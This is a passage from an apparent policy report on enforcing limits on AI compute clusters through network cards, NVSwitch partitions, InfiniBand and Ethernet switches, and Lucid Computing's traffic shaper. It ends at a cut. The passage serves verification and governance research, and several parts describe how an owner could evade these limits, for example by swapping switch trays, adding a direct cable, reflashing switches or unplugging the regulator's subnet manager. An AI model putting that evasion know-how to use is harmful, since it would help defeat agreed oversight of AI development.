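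Petrie and Aarne argue for the card largely because of who can build and inspect it. The GPU's design is secret and NVIDIA controls its firmware, so rival governments might not trust the company's assurance that the chip enforces the rule and does nothing else. A separate card could have a published design, and inspectors could compare random samples with it. The card is also simpler than a general-purpose processor, so there are fewer places where a flaw could go unnoticed. Amazon's Nitro system already uses network cards as a security boundary between customers who share a server.

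The card has to keep up with all the traffic, though, and needs replacing as networks get faster. Big cloud companies have built their own hardware and software for managing and encrypting traffic, and Petrie and Aarne expect that replacing these would be possible but costly. Petrie and colleagues also point out that, because the guarantee processor is a separate part, someone could divert accelerators before it is added, unless the accelerators are designed not to run without it.

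For a peer limit alone, the GPU's processor seems the better choice if NVIDIA will write the firmware and the other parties will trust it. The case for the card is strongest when either condition fails, but then most of the security depends on the enclosure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) also favors an approach outside the chip, and builds on proposals for recording and limiting a cluster's network traffic.

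No version of the FlexHEG network card seems to be in use. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power consumption instead. The nearest practical test may be the 18-month project described in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. In that project, a programmable card called a FlexNIC and a separate traffic shaper enforce network restrictions on servers containing H100s, and a government-funded team will try to break the protections. According to Amodo, that team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

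### How the attempts compare on the four questions

| | Software counter | DPU limit on each tray | Network card in a sealed enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists tampering | no | against the server's software, but not against an owner who controls the DPU | against most owners, but probably not against a state |
| Vendor that must cooperate | none | none for a basic limit; the DPU's maker to lock out the owner | the makers of the card and enclosure |
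| Easy to swap or bypass | yes, by changing the program | yes, by replacing the DPU or adding another card | only by opening the enclosure |
| Retrofit | within weeks | yes, with new cards and cabling where needed | possible in principle, but nobody has shown it at scale |

The software counter is the only one an operator could install almost immediately. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate it would take engineers a couple of person-weeks. This makes it a reasonable choice for a company that wants to publish evidence about its own conduct, but it is a poor basis for an agreement between rivals.

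The main practical argument for a new network card is that it could be retrofitted to existing servers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI development, and *Secure, Governable Chips* gives a similar estimate. A replacement card could be in use sooner, and AWS uses its own cards in NVIDIA racks, which suggests that the accelerator's maker needn't build the card. Petrie and Aarne wanted systems ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but the work was still at the prototype and pilot stage in 2026, so that date looks very optimistic.

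The enclosure would be the hardest part to retrofit. An operator would have to shut down each server, let inspectors check it for hidden connections, and seal it without blocking the cooling. Inspectors might start with seals and cameras on racks already in service and leave tamper-responsive enclosures for later equipment. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but the cost per device is unknown. That cost matters because an owner who needs thousands of unrestricted GPUs has to open many enclosures, although one who wants a bridge between two pods may need to open only a few.

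## NVSwitch partitions: peer limits in the rack's own switches

Network cards can't limit NVLink traffic, but NVIDIA already offers a way to limit it in the NVSwitches. Its management software can divide the GPUs in a server or rack into partitions, so that each GPU can communicate over NVLink only with others in its partition.

NVIDIA built partitions for cloud companies that rent parts of one machine to different customers, not for governance. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* gives this as the main use and advises operators to check whether they need partitions, since job-scheduling software often provides enough isolation. Even so, partitions have become an ordinary feature of cloud software. Many operators run their clusters with Kubernetes, whose *Fabric Manager partitioning* describes a driver that turns partitions on and off for individual jobs. OpenNebula's *NVIDIA Fabric Manager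 (AF)* describes a similar feature in a platform for building private clouds.

### How the switch keeps two GPUs apart

GPUs read and write one another's memory directly over NVLink. Each request carries an address, and the NVSwitch looks it up in a routing table to find the port that leads to the right GPU. If the table has no route from one GPU to another, the first GPU cannot address the second.

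In servers with eight GPUs, a program called Fabric Manager controls these routes. Suppose a cloud company rents out four of the eight GPUs in an H100 server. According to NVIDIA, the process is as follows:

1. The company's software chooses a group of four from the list of partitions that Fabric Manager supports.
2. It asks Fabric Manager to activate the partition. The request fails if another active partition is using any of the four GPUs.
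3. Fabric Manager programs the NVSwitches to deny access to GPUs outside the partition.
4. The company starts the customer's virtual machine, which receives the four GPUs but has no access to the switches.
5. When the customer leaves, the company deactivates the partition, which removes its routes, and resets the GPUs.

The switches store the routes in their own hardware, so existing partitions keep working if Fabric Manager stops running. An owner therefore can't lift the limit just by killing the program.

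A partition either allows traffic between two GPUs or blocks it completely. In the H100 generation, a request that fails the switch's access check stalls the GPU's NVLink traffic, and the driver aborts the job. NVIDIA expects this only when someone has set up a partition incorrectly. A partition therefore works as a list of permitted peers, but it can't provide the slow connection to the outside that a Fixed Set allows, so training data, requests and answers have to travel through the network cards.

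### From eight GPUs to 72

NVIDIA sells its eight-GPU design to server makers as a ready-made board called HGX, with the NVSwitches already on it. Fabric Manager offers 15 partitions by default on the B200 and B300 versions:

| GPUs in the partition | Number available | Members | NVLink links in use per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1–8 | 18 |
| 4 | 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 18 |
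| 1 | 8 | each GPU alone | 0 |

An operator can mix sizes, for example one group of four and two pairs. The members of a pair keep all 18 links, so a partition limits how many peers a GPU has but not how fast it exchanges data with them. Operators can replace the default groups by listing their own in a plain text file. NVIDIA's sample file puts GPUs 1, 2, 5 and 6 together.

The 72-GPU racks allow much more freedom. A group can be any size up to the whole rack, but each GPU can belong to only one group at a time, according to NVIDIA's guide to partitions on the GB200 (2025). An administrator can define a group by rack slots or by a 64-bit number NVIDIA assigns to each GPU at manufacture.

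If a partition is defined by slot, a GPU joins it as soon as a technician inserts its tray, which makes it easy to repair the rack but also to substitute another GPU. If the partition is defined by chip number, a replacement stays outside until an administrator adds it. This is closer to a Fixed Set's list, but a Fixed Set would also require the chip to prove its identity with a secret key.

By default, a rack starts with all 72 GPUs in one partition. If the operator turns this default off, no GPU can reach another over NVLink until someone creates a partition. That would be much safer for a regulator, because restarting the rack would cut connections instead of opening them. NVIDIA also lists default and user-defined partitions for the GB300.

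In NVIDIA's example of splitting a rack in half, an administrator logs in to one of the switch trays, deletes the default partition with a single command, creates two empty ones and adds 36 GPUs to each. The GPUs then need a reset, so the operator has to pause customers' jobs.

Splitting the rack like this would barely slow a training run. If the two halves had to exchange the 140 GB of gradients from the Fixed Set example, each of the 36 GPUs in a half would send about 3.9 GB, which takes about 0.004 seconds over NVLink. With NVLink blocked, sending the same data through the ConnectX-8 cards would take about 0.04 seconds. NVIDIA warns that partitions don't isolate storage or other networks, so a regulator would have to limit those separately.

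Partitions are most useful when pods are smaller than a rack, such as when a rack is divided into nine pods of eight GPUs. If a pod fills the whole rack, the NVSwitches matter only if NVLink extends to another rack.

### 1,296 links and 18 chips

Each GPU in a GB200 or GB300 rack has 18 NVLink links. NVIDIA gives 144 ports for each of the rack's nine switch trays, and LightCounting, a market research firm, counts two switch chips per tray. The two sides match exactly:

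- GPUs: 72 × 18 links = 1,296
- switches: 9 trays × 2 chips × 72 ports = 1,296

Each of the rack's 72 GPUs has one link to its own port on each of the 18 switch chips. Two GPUs can therefore exchange data through any of the chips, so a rule that blocks traffic between them has to be in all 18.

Suppose 17 of the rack's 18 switch chips enforce a split between its two halves, but the owner gets the last one to carry traffic between them. Each GPU then has one link to the other half. That link carries 50 GB/s each way, an eighteenth of the usual bandwidth, but 36 such links could still move the 140 GB in about 0.08 seconds. Enforcing the split in only 17 chips is therefore hardly better than not enforcing it. The owner would also have to change the routing on the GPUs, because NVIDIA's software sets routes there as well as in the switches.

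An HGX B200 board has only two switch chips, and each GPU has nine links to each. There are fewer chips to check, but if one were open, each GPU would still have half its NVLink bandwidth, or 450 GB/s each way.

The port count also helps regulators because a rack with 72 GPUs has no spare NVLink ports, so its owner can't connect it to a second rack over NVLink without disconnecting some GPUs. NVIDIA's guide covers a two-rack version of the GB200 with 36 GPUs and nine switch trays in each rack. If each of those trays also has 144 ports, the GPUs in each rack use 648 of its 1,296 ports and leave 648 free. NVIDIA joins the two racks into a single group of 72 GPUs with trunk links between their switches.

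NVIDIA says this generation of NVLink can connect up to 576 GPUs, more than twice the number in the Bureau of Industry and Security's example of a restricted set. A regulator who draws the boundary around each rack would need to confirm that no trunk links cross it, or have the switches keep any such links disabled.

An operator who wants to comply can easily load the same rule into all 18 chips, because one switch tray in each rack acts as the leader and runs a controller for the others. According to NVIDIA's *NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation*, the controller's two main parts are a subnet manager, which fills in the switches' routing tables, and a version of Fabric Manager, which manages the partitions and the routing on the GPUs. But anyone who takes over the leader can also remove the limits on all 18 chips at once.

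### Taking control away from the operator

Today the operator can change any partition. On an HGX server, an administrator can edit the file that lists the partitions and restart Fabric Manager. In a rack, the administrator needs the leader switch's password to do this. NVIDIA notes in its setup instructions that the password at that stage is typically "admin".

Like the BlueField's zero-trust mode, partitions protect against tenants but not against the operator. The operator runs the controlling software in a separate virtual machine that tenants can't reach. A peer limit would need to keep that software out of the operator's reach as well.

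The most important change would be for NVIDIA to write switch firmware that rejects any partition that breaks a rule signed by the regulator. It would be better for the regulator to sign a general rule, such as a maximum of eight GPUs per partition, and let the operator arrange the GPUs freely within it. Signing each partition would be impractical in a cloud, where partitions change as customers come and go, and users of NVIDIA's own data-centre software can create them through a programming interface.

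A maximum size would be easier to enforce here than in a network card, because the controller has a complete list of each partition's members. But every tray would need to check the signature itself, because an owner could replace the leader's software and send forged routes to the other trays.

NVIDIA would also have to lock the controller so that the operator could not replace it or write to the routing tables some other way. This looks more practical in a rack, where the controller runs on a processor inside the switch tray, separate from the servers that hold the GPUs. NVIDIA could restrict the switch's administrator account while leaving the operator in control of the servers.

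With an HGX board, Fabric Manager runs on the server itself. In the B200 and B300 versions, the server manages the NVSwitches through a network chip on the board, which can also be used to reset them. Locking Fabric Manager would achieve little if the owner could send commands to the switches with a different program. The check would have to be in the switch chips' firmware.

For attestation, each of the nine trays could sign a statement of its firmware and the active routes in both its chips. The statement could include the rack's serial number, which the management software reads from a memory chip on the cable cartridge (the block of copper wiring at the back of the rack). A verifier would need all nine statements, and would need new ones regularly, because an operator can change partitions while the rack is in service.

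NVIDIA's *nvswitch-audit* program already does part of this. It reads the routing tables from the switch hardware and prints the number of links between each pair of GPUs. On an A100 board split into two groups of four, it should report 12 links for every pair in the same group and none for pairs in different groups. This would be better evidence than a fingerprint of the firmware alone. But the program runs on the operator's machine, where the operator could alter its output, and NVIDIA doesn't support it on B200 or B300 boards. A regulator would need the switch itself to produce and sign these link counts.

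Operators can already partition the HGX servers and GB200 or GB300 racks now in service, with no new parts. NVIDIA might be able to send signed rules to these machines in a firmware update, if their switches can reject software that NVIDIA hasn't signed and their owners agree to install the update.

### Replacing the switch

The NVSwitches on an HGX board are soldered next to the GPUs. To get rid of a switch chip that enforces a limit, an owner would have to solder in a replacement or find another board. A specialised workshop might manage to replace the chips, but doing so for hundreds of servers would be slow and would risk damaging expensive boards.

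The rack is much easier to alter. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, shows that the rack's nine switch trays have front handles for pulling them out. Operators need to replace failed trays, so NVIDIA's partition guide includes a maintenance procedure for them.

One replacement tray could defeat the limit. Its two chips would give every GPU two open links to the rest of the rack, or 100 GB/s each way, as much as a ConnectX-8 card provides. As with network cards, NVIDIA could pair the GPUs with approved trays, but a rejected tray would reduce the bandwidth of the whole rack until someone replaced it.

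The owner has fewer sources of substitutes for an NVSwitch than for a network card. AWS can use its own cards in NVIDIA racks, but no other company appears to sell a switch that works in place of an NVSwitch, so a substitute tray would have to come from NVIDIA or another rack. If NVIDIA put the limit in all new trays, the main risk would be trays sold before the change, and their number would shrink as they failed or their owners retired them.

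### AMD's racks and UALink

AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes Helios, a competitor to NVIDIA's rack that connects 72 MI455X GPUs through UALoE, a version of the UALink standard that runs over Ethernet. AMD has its own Fabric Manager, and operators can divide the rack into isolated groups called vPods, which do much the same job as NVIDIA's partitions.

UALink is an open standard for scale-up networks, so one company can make the accelerators and another the switches. *Evolving UALink and UEC as the Gold Standard for Accelerator Connectivity* (Goel, 2025) describes NVLink as locked to one vendor and reports that Broadcom and Marvell are working on UALink switches. Goel works for Siemens EDA, which sells tools for testing UALink designs and so benefits if UALink succeeds.

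AMD's Helios rack has a similar physical problem. Each GPU has 18 connections spread across separate switch trays. At 800 gigabits per second each, the speed Goel gives for a UALink port, the rack's GPU connections total about 260 TB/s in both directions combined, which matches AMD's figure. One unrestricted connection would still give each GPU 100 GB/s each way. AMD also designed the rack to keep running when one path fails. An owner who found a single tray without the limit could remove the other trays and continue at a lower speed.

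NVSwitch and UALink differ mainly in whose cooperation a regulator would need. NVIDIA makes the GPUs, the NVSwitches and the controller, so it could build the whole limit alone, but if it refused, the regulator would have no other supplier to approach. With UALink, a switch maker could add a limit to its own product even if the accelerator maker wasn't interested. A government might also trust a switch more if it came from a company that didn't sell the accelerators, or if several companies built switches to the same published design.

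Operators can choose between switch suppliers, so one who wanted to avoid the limit would buy a switch without it. The regulator would then have to persuade every switch maker to include the limit, or get AMD to make accelerators that accept only switches with an approved limit. AMD would probably have to help either way, because its Fabric Manager sets up the vPods.

The companies behind UALink could make this easier by adding a common format for signed partition rules to the standard. Goel lists encryption and authentication among UALink's security features, which could help an accelerator recognise an approved switch. They would limit the accelerator's peers only if someone other than the owner controlled the keys or the list of approved devices. Competitors could take years to agree on the format, but if they all had to include it, none would lose sales to a rival for doing so.

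UALink makes the question more pressing because the standard allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one pod, four times as many as in the bureau's example, and all of them could exchange data at full speed without using a network card. Because AMD runs UALink over Ethernet, companies that already make Ethernet switches may find it easier to enter this market. Operators would then have more choice, but a regulator would have to persuade more companies.

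## InfiniBand and Ethernet switches between racks

Data that leaves a rack through its network cards next reaches a standalone InfiniBand or Ethernet switch on the scale-out network. Cloud companies already use these switches to block traffic between different customers' machines, so the basic tools for a peer limit exist.

Switches are attractive to a regulator because there are few of them. NVIDIA's Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switch has 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second, and its Spectrum-X800 Ethernet switch has 64 (TrendForce, 2025). Eight GB300 racks have 576 ConnectX-8 network cards. If half of each switch's ports lead to the cards and half to the layer of switches above, eight InfiniBand switches or 18 Ethernet switches can connect all 576 cards.

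Each of these bottom-layer switches needs the rule, just as each NVSwitch in a rack does. Suppose an operator spreads each rack's 72 cards evenly over eight InfiniBand switches, and one switch lacks the rule. The nine cards that each rack has on that switch can together send 900 GB/s, so two racks could exchange the 140 GB of gradients from the Fixed Set example in about 0.16 seconds.

### How InfiniBand partition keys work

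An InfiniBand network has a central program, called the subnet manager, that finds every card and switch, gives each an address and fills in the switches' routing tables. It can run on a server, on an appliance or inside a switch. According to NVIDIA, a subnet manager running inside a switch can manage up to 2,048 nodes.

The subnet manager can also divide the network into partitions. These serve the same purpose as NVLink partitions within a rack, but the network enforces them by checking a number in each packet. NVIDIA's InfiniBand security guide describes the process:

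1. An administrator assigns cards to partitions in the management software, which identifies each card by a 64-bit number.
2. The subnet manager writes the matching partition keys into a table in each card. If the administrator has turned on enforcement in the switches, it also writes them into the switch port next to the card.
3. A program that wants to send data uses a key from its card's table. It can't choose a partition that the card doesn't belong to.
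4. The sending card puts the key in the packet.
5. The switch port and the receiving card compare the key with their own tables and discard the packet if it doesn't match.

Fifteen of a key's 16 bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit shows whether the card is a full or limited member. Two keys match only if they are for the same partition and at least one belongs to a full member. Limited members can therefore exchange data with full members but not with each other.

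The partition check is compulsory in network cards but optional in switches, according to *InfiniBand Partitioning*, a set of slides from the IETF, the internet standards body. A regulator should probably require it in both cards and switches, because the cards are inside the owner's servers and there are many more of them to inspect than switches.

#### Two racks that share storage

Suppose racks A and B use the same storage system over InfiniBand. (In a GB300 cluster, storage traffic normally goes through the BlueField cards instead.) Three partitions let both racks reach the storage but not each other:

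| | Partition 1 | Partition 2 | Partition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in rack A | full | none | limited |
| Cards in rack B | none | full | limited |
| Storage system | none | none | full |

Cards in rack A can communicate with each other through partition 1 and with the storage system through partition 3. A packet from rack A to rack B fails with either partition's key. Rack B has no entry for partition 1, and both racks are limited members of partition 3, so they cannot communicate with each other through it.

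InfiniBand also has a default partition, which lets the subnet manager reach every device. If the racks were full members, they could use it to get around the other three partitions. NVIDIA advises operators to make all servers limited members.

Racks A and B could still communicate through the storage system, because rack A can save a 140 GB file and rack B can read it. Blocking files of that size would also block ordinary backups of a model's weights. A partition key can't slow this traffic because it only admits or rejects packets, so the storage system's ports would also need a speed limit.

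### Virtual networks, access lists and rate limits

Each Ethernet switch runs its own operating system and doesn't depend on a subnet manager. Administrators usually configure many switches at once with automation software, and they have three main tools for controlling which devices can communicate with each other.

Ethernet's closest equivalent to an InfiniBand partition is a virtual network, which makes a group of ports behave as if they had their own switch. The older version, VLAN, marks each packet with a 12-bit number, enough for about 4,000 networks. Large clouds often use VXLAN, which wraps each packet in another one carrying a 24-bit number, enough for about 16 million. TechIntelPro's *Netris Extends AI Network Automation to NVIDIA BlueField DPUs* (2026) describes software that sets up these networks across both NVIDIA's Ethernet switches and its BlueField cards. The software can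 separate customers who share a server, even when each has only one GPU.

An access list is a set of rules that the switch compares with each packet in order, applying the first one that matches. A rate limit caps the speed of a port, or of the packets that match a particular rule. For the two racks that share storage, the ports facing rack A could have this list:

1. Allow packets to other cards in rack A at full speed.
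2. Allow packets to the storage system, up to a fixed rate.
3. Drop everything else.

The ports facing rack B would have the equivalent list.

As with network cards, the administrator has to divide a rack-wide cap, in this case among the switch ports. If 72 ports share 1 GB/s equally, each gets about 14 MB/s. When a card sends faster than its port allows, the switch can briefly buffer the excess, but at 100 GB/s even a 100 MB buffer fills in about a millisecond. The switch then has to drop packets or signal the card to pause. Dropped packets have to be sent again, so the useful speed may fall well below the cap. The limit still holds, but permitted work could run slower than the regulator intended.

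If each rack is its own pod, the administrator needs no lists of peers and can slow every switch port that leads to the rack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests special network equipment with two speed settings, about 1 megabit per second and 400 gigabits per second, that inspectors could check physically. This equipment would be much easier to inspect than thousands of lines of switch settings.

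#### Moved cables and copied identities

An Ethernet rule set on a switch port applies to whatever is at the other end of the cable. If a technician moves a cable from a rack B port to a rack A port, the network card at the other end joins rack A's network.

InfiniBand partitions are usually assigned by card instead. Each card is identified by a 64-bit number stored in its flash memory, and NVIDIA warns that an untrusted card could report a false one. The subnet manager isolates cards with duplicate numbers, but it won't find a duplicate if the genuine card is switched off.

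NVIDIA's solution is a file that lists which card or switch should be at the other end of each switch port. The subnet manager regularly compares the network with this file and can isolate any device that isn't in it. A regulator could use the file as a list of permitted cards and cabling. The comparison wouldn't detect a substitute card that copied a permitted card's ID number and was connected to the same port, so each card would also have to prove its identity with a secret key.

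### The operator runs the manager

Like zero-trust mode and NVLink partitions, all these tools restrain tenants but not the operator. According to NVIDIA, InfiniBand partitions are entries in a text file on the switch or Linux computer that runs the subnet manager. An operator can join two pods by editing that file. On Ethernet, the operator can delete a line from an access list or raise a rate limit.

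This is why the tools don't yet amount to governance. Ansari likewise notes that the Fixed Set's enforced bandwidth restriction does not yet exist.

A regulator could run the subnet manager in a locked box at the data centre. InfiniBand suits this well because cards and switches can require a management key before they accept new settings. The regulator would keep the keys, so the operator could use the network but not change its partitions.

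NVIDIA's design also has to allow for a manager that fails. When a device receives a command with the wrong management key, it reports this to the manager and waits for a reply. If none comes within a set time (NVIDIA recommends 60 seconds), the key stops protecting the device and another manager can take over. An owner who unplugged the regulator's box could probably start a new manager about a minute later and write new partitions.

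The regulator could make the waiting time infinite, but then a backup manager without the keys couldn't take over after a real failure. The regulator would also have to be involved in the operator's daily work, because servers fail and the operator adds new ones.

Signed rules would interfere less with operators, who could still rearrange their networks within the rules. NVIDIA could write firmware for its InfiniBand switches that accepts a partition table only if it satisfies a rule the regulator has signed. On Ethernet, the switch's operating system would need to check virtual networks, access lists and rate limits in the same way.

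### One InfiniBand supplier and many Ethernet makers

NVIDIA makes almost all InfiniBand switches, so a regulator would have one company to persuade. The main exception is in China, where the server maker Sugon introduced its own version, scaleFabric, in March 2026. *ScaleFabric* (Lockwood, 2026) lists a 400-gigabit network card and two switches with 80 ports each. Ma reports in the Global Times article *中国填补国产智算系统“关键空白”* that Sugon itself developed everything from the switch chip to the management software. NVIDIA's cooperation would therefore not limit a cluster built with scaleFabric.

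Most new AI clusters use Ethernet. It accounted for more than two thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in 2025, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand* (2026). Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) reports that Ethernet sales kept growing rapidly and that Ethernet switches for scale-up networks entered volume production.

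No company dominates this market. Dell'Oro Group (2026) ranks Celestica first in Ethernet switches for AI clusters in the second quarter of 2026, followed by NVIDIA, Arista and Cisco. IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026), which covers data-centre switches of all kinds, puts NVIDIA at 21.5% of first-quarter revenue and Arista at 20.7%.

Celestica is a contract manufacturer that builds switches for large cloud companies. IEEE ComSoc (2026) describes makers of "white-box" switches, which let buyers pick the software, as the top choice of the biggest AI cloud operators. A regulator that made an agreement only with the well-known brands would miss many of the largest clusters.

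Fewer companies make the chips inside the switches. IEIT Systems, a Chinese maker of servers and switches, says four chips dominate the class that handles 51.2 terabits per second: NVIDIA's Spectrum-4, Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, Cisco's Silicon One G200 and Marvell's Teralynx 10. All four companies are based in the United States. The US government could therefore reach many switch brands through a few chip makers, although it would probably miss Huawei, which designs its own chips.

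A limit in the chip would take longer to introduce than one in software, because the chips normally apply whatever rules the operating system loads and would need some way to check a signature themselves.

#### Open software helps both sides

Morgan (2026) notes in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking* that the largest cloud companies separate the operating system from the switch. SONiC, a widely used open-source system that Microsoft started, runs on chips from several makers. NVIDIA offers its own system, Cumulus Linux, for its Ethernet switches, along with material on using SONiC on them.

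SONiC makes it much easier for a regulator to buy switches that enforce limits on which chips may communicate. The regulator could pay engineers to add signed rules to SONiC and publish the code so that rival governments could examine it. It could then order switches from several manufacturers, so no single supplier could block the project or set the price.

An evader benefits in the same way. The networking company NADDOD sells a switch with Broadcom's newer Tomahawk 6 chip and 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second, according to AI Infra Summit (2026). The switch supports ONIE, a small program that installs an operating system of the buyer's choice. Unless the maker had locked the switch, an owner could use ONIE to replace the regulator's version of SONiC with the ordinary one. The owner could instead buy new switches of this type, and nine would be enough for the bottom layer of the eight-rack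 cluster.

The owner of an InfiniBand cluster could take the same route, because ConnectX-8 cards also work with Ethernet. The change would require new switch settings and perhaps new cables, but TrendForce puts the cost of Ethernet hardware at about a third of InfiniBand's. This makes NVIDIA's near-monopoly on InfiniBand switches less useful to a regulator. To close this route, NVIDIA would have to limit the cards too.

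### Secure boot in current switches

Signed rules in a switch again depend on secure boot. Cisco says its switches have it, along with a built-in device identity.

*The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020), a study for the security company F-Secure, examined counterfeit Cisco office switches that an IT firm had unknowingly bought. It found no back doors, but one counterfeit exploited a previously unknown flaw in a security component to bypass secure boot. Newer Cisco software for the same range of switches also checks the device's built-in identity, and Cisco advises owners to install it before adding a switch to their network.

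These were inexpensive office switches, and the counterfeiters only wanted them to pass as genuine. The owner of a large AI cluster would have more money and a stronger motive. But the study shows that a flaw in one component can defeat secure boot, even in a product from an experienced maker.

Secure boot on a white-box switch is little use to a regulator if the buyer can add a signing key and use it to sign other software. The manufacturer would have to lock in the regulator's key before delivery. Buyers could then no longer freely choose the switch's software, which is one of the main reasons for buying a white-box switch. Operators would probably accept this only if a law or treaty required it.

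As with network cards, attestation would have to cover the switch's active rules as well as its software. Even then, it wouldn't reveal that the owner had moved the cables to another switch. To prevent that, the network cards would have to refuse to work without an approved switch. Only NVIDIA could add this feature to ConnectX cards, so even a regulator that bought its switches from another company would need NVIDIA's help.

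Limits are easier to retrofit in switches than in accelerators or network cards. Operators can turn on partitions, access lists and rate limits in the switches they already have. To make the limits harder for the operator to bypass, a regulator could replace the bottom-layer switches with locked ones. In the eight-rack cluster, this means replacing between eight and 18 switches instead of opening 144 compute trays.

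### A cable between two cards

Two network cards can exchange data over a direct cable, without a switch. Ethernet cards need little more than addresses to do this. InfiniBand cards also need a subnet manager, which the owner has to run on one of the servers. The cards still check partition keys, but the owner's subnet manager sets them.

A single cable between two racks could bypass the limit. The GPUs in each rack would combine their gradients over NVLink and pass the result to the GPU whose network card is connected to the cable. A ConnectX-8 can send 100 GB/s, so sending the 140 GB of gradients would take 1.4 seconds, compared with 140 seconds under a cap of 1 GB/s. With two such cables per rack, the owner could connect many racks in a ring, and each exchange would take just under 2.8 seconds.

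*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* expects limits on connections to require cable inspections, in-person audits and cameras, with tamper-resistant enclosures to stop owners from rewiring a cluster after the inspectors leave. The switches can help with part of this work. If all 576 cards in eight racks should be connected to a switch, an inspector can compare the list of registered cards with the list of active ports. A missing connection may only mean that a card has failed, but someone would have to inspect the cable in person. This check would not reveal a card that the owner had never registered.

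## Lucid Computing's traffic shaper at the rack boundary

Network cards and switches need new firmware from their makers before they can enforce a limit that the operator can't lift. Lucid Computing's 2026 design avoids that need by adding separate boxes and leaving the chips, cards and switches unchanged. It is meant to let an outsider confirm that an operator who claims only to serve models isn't training one much larger than today's biggest.

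### What the operator installs

The design has four parts:

1. **Pods.** The operator divides the cluster into pods just big enough to serve the largest permitted model. Lucid uses one GB200 NVL72 rack with 72 GPUs per pod. It sizes the pod for a mixture-of-experts model of six trillion parameters, its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable. The weights take up 6 TB of the rack's 13.5 TB of GPU memory.
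2. **A traffic shaper on each pod's uplink**, its one connection to the outside. The shaper counts the bytes in each direction and slows the traffic if the average over a minute exceeds the cap.
3. **A random router.** It sends each request to a randomly chosen pod in a group of at least 100. Pods accept traffic only from the router, so neither a user nor another pod can address a particular pod.
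4. **Physical security**, to keep the operator from connecting pods by some other route.

No traffic leaving the rack may bypass the shaper, so the operator would have to unplug the fast network cards that normally connect the rack's GPUs to other racks. NVLink still works at full speed inside the rack.

### Why serving fits under 1 Gbit/s

Lucid based the cap on the most data that a busy pod could plausibly need. To read a token, the model performs two operations for each parameter it uses. The six-trillion-parameter model uses about 400 billion of its parameters per token, so reading one takes 8 × 10¹¹ operations. At half its peak speed, the rack performs 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second:

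3.6 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 8 × 10¹¹ = 450,000 tokens read per second

At four bytes per token, that is 1.8 MB/s of incoming text, or 5 to 6 MB/s with encryption and formatting. Images need more data per token, so a pod that handled mostly images might take in 30 to 60 MB/s.

Writing is slower because the GPUs must read the weights from memory again for every new token. Lucid estimates they can do this about 90 times per second. With a little over 1,000 conversations running at once, the pod writes about 100,000 tokens per second, or 1 to 2 MB/s of text.

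Lucid therefore recommends a cap of 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) per pod in each direction, or about 14 Mbit/s per GPU. This is at least twice Lucid's worst case for serving. The cap is 125 times the one Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose in July 2026, but it applies to a pod with 36 times as many GPUs.

The estimate for outgoing text is probably too low for a chat service. Such services often send each token separately, and nacicankaya allows 250 bytes for a token with its formatting. At that size, 100,000 tokens per second would be 25 MB/s, still only a fifth of the cap.

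Loading the model is harder. Sending 6 TB of weights through the shaper would take about 13 hours, and the 4 TB of local storage in Lucid's example pod couldn't hold a copy. An operator who updated the model or lost power would need an exception to the cap.

### How random routing slows training

Suppose the owner wants to train a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the permitted size. Training takes more memory than serving because the chips must also store gradients and other working values. Lucid assumes eight bytes per parameter, or 480 TB in total. A pod has 30.5 TB of memory, including that of its general-purpose processors, so the owner needs at least 16 pods to hold one copy.

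The obvious method is pipeline parallelism, with one stage (a group of consecutive layers) in each pod. Since pods can't contact each other directly, an outside program would have to collect each stage's results and send them back in, disguised as a request. Only about one pod in 16 holds the stage that needs them, so the program would have to send them about 16 times on average. Each delivery to a wrong pod would also use up part of that pod's cap.

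Lucid's formula gives a lower bound on the slowdown:

I ≥ τ₀ × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × β)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this case |
|---|---|---|
| I | how many times longer training takes on the same GPUs | to be calculated |
| τ₀ | tokens per second that each pod could train on without limits | 12,000 |
| S | number of stages | 16 |
| b | bytes sent from one stage to the next for each token | 32,768 |
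| f | share of pods that hold the stage needed | 30.5 ÷ 480, about 1/16 |
| β | cap on data entering a pod | 125 MB/s |

The value of τ₀ assumes that the pod achieves 40% of its peak speed and that the model uses four trillion parameters per token. The value of b assumes that each stage passes on 16,384 numbers of two bytes each. A token crosses the 15 boundaries between stages once going forward and once coming back, which gives the factor 2(S − 1). The calculation then runs as follows:

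- data each token needs: 30 × 32,768 bytes ≈ 0.98 MB
- data sent, including wrong deliveries: 0.98 MB ÷ (30.5 ÷ 480) ≈ 15.5 MB
- training speed per pod: 125 MB/s ÷ 15.5 MB ≈ 8.1 tokens per second
- slowdown: 12,000 ÷ 8.1 ≈ 1,500

If the owner could compress the results to a quarter of their size without harming training, the slowdown would fall to a factor of about 370. An owner who used only the GPUs' own memory would need 36 stages, and training would be about 7,800 times slower.

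Lucid describes a training run that 440 unrestricted pods could finish in three months. Even with compression, 10,000 restricted pods (720,000 GPUs) would need about four years to finish it.

### How far to trust the estimate

These figures are estimates, not measurements. Lucid produced the analysis with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and describes the step about wrong deliveries as heuristic. Most of Lucid's assumptions favour the owner, such as that no hardware fails and that the chips can always compute while data is in transit. The real slowdown could therefore be larger, unless the owner has a better method than those Lucid considered.

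Nobody had built or attacked the system when Lucid published the design. The company was working on a prototype that testers would try to defeat at a partner's cluster over the following months. As of early December 2026, no public report of the results seems to exist.

#### Who assigns pods to routers

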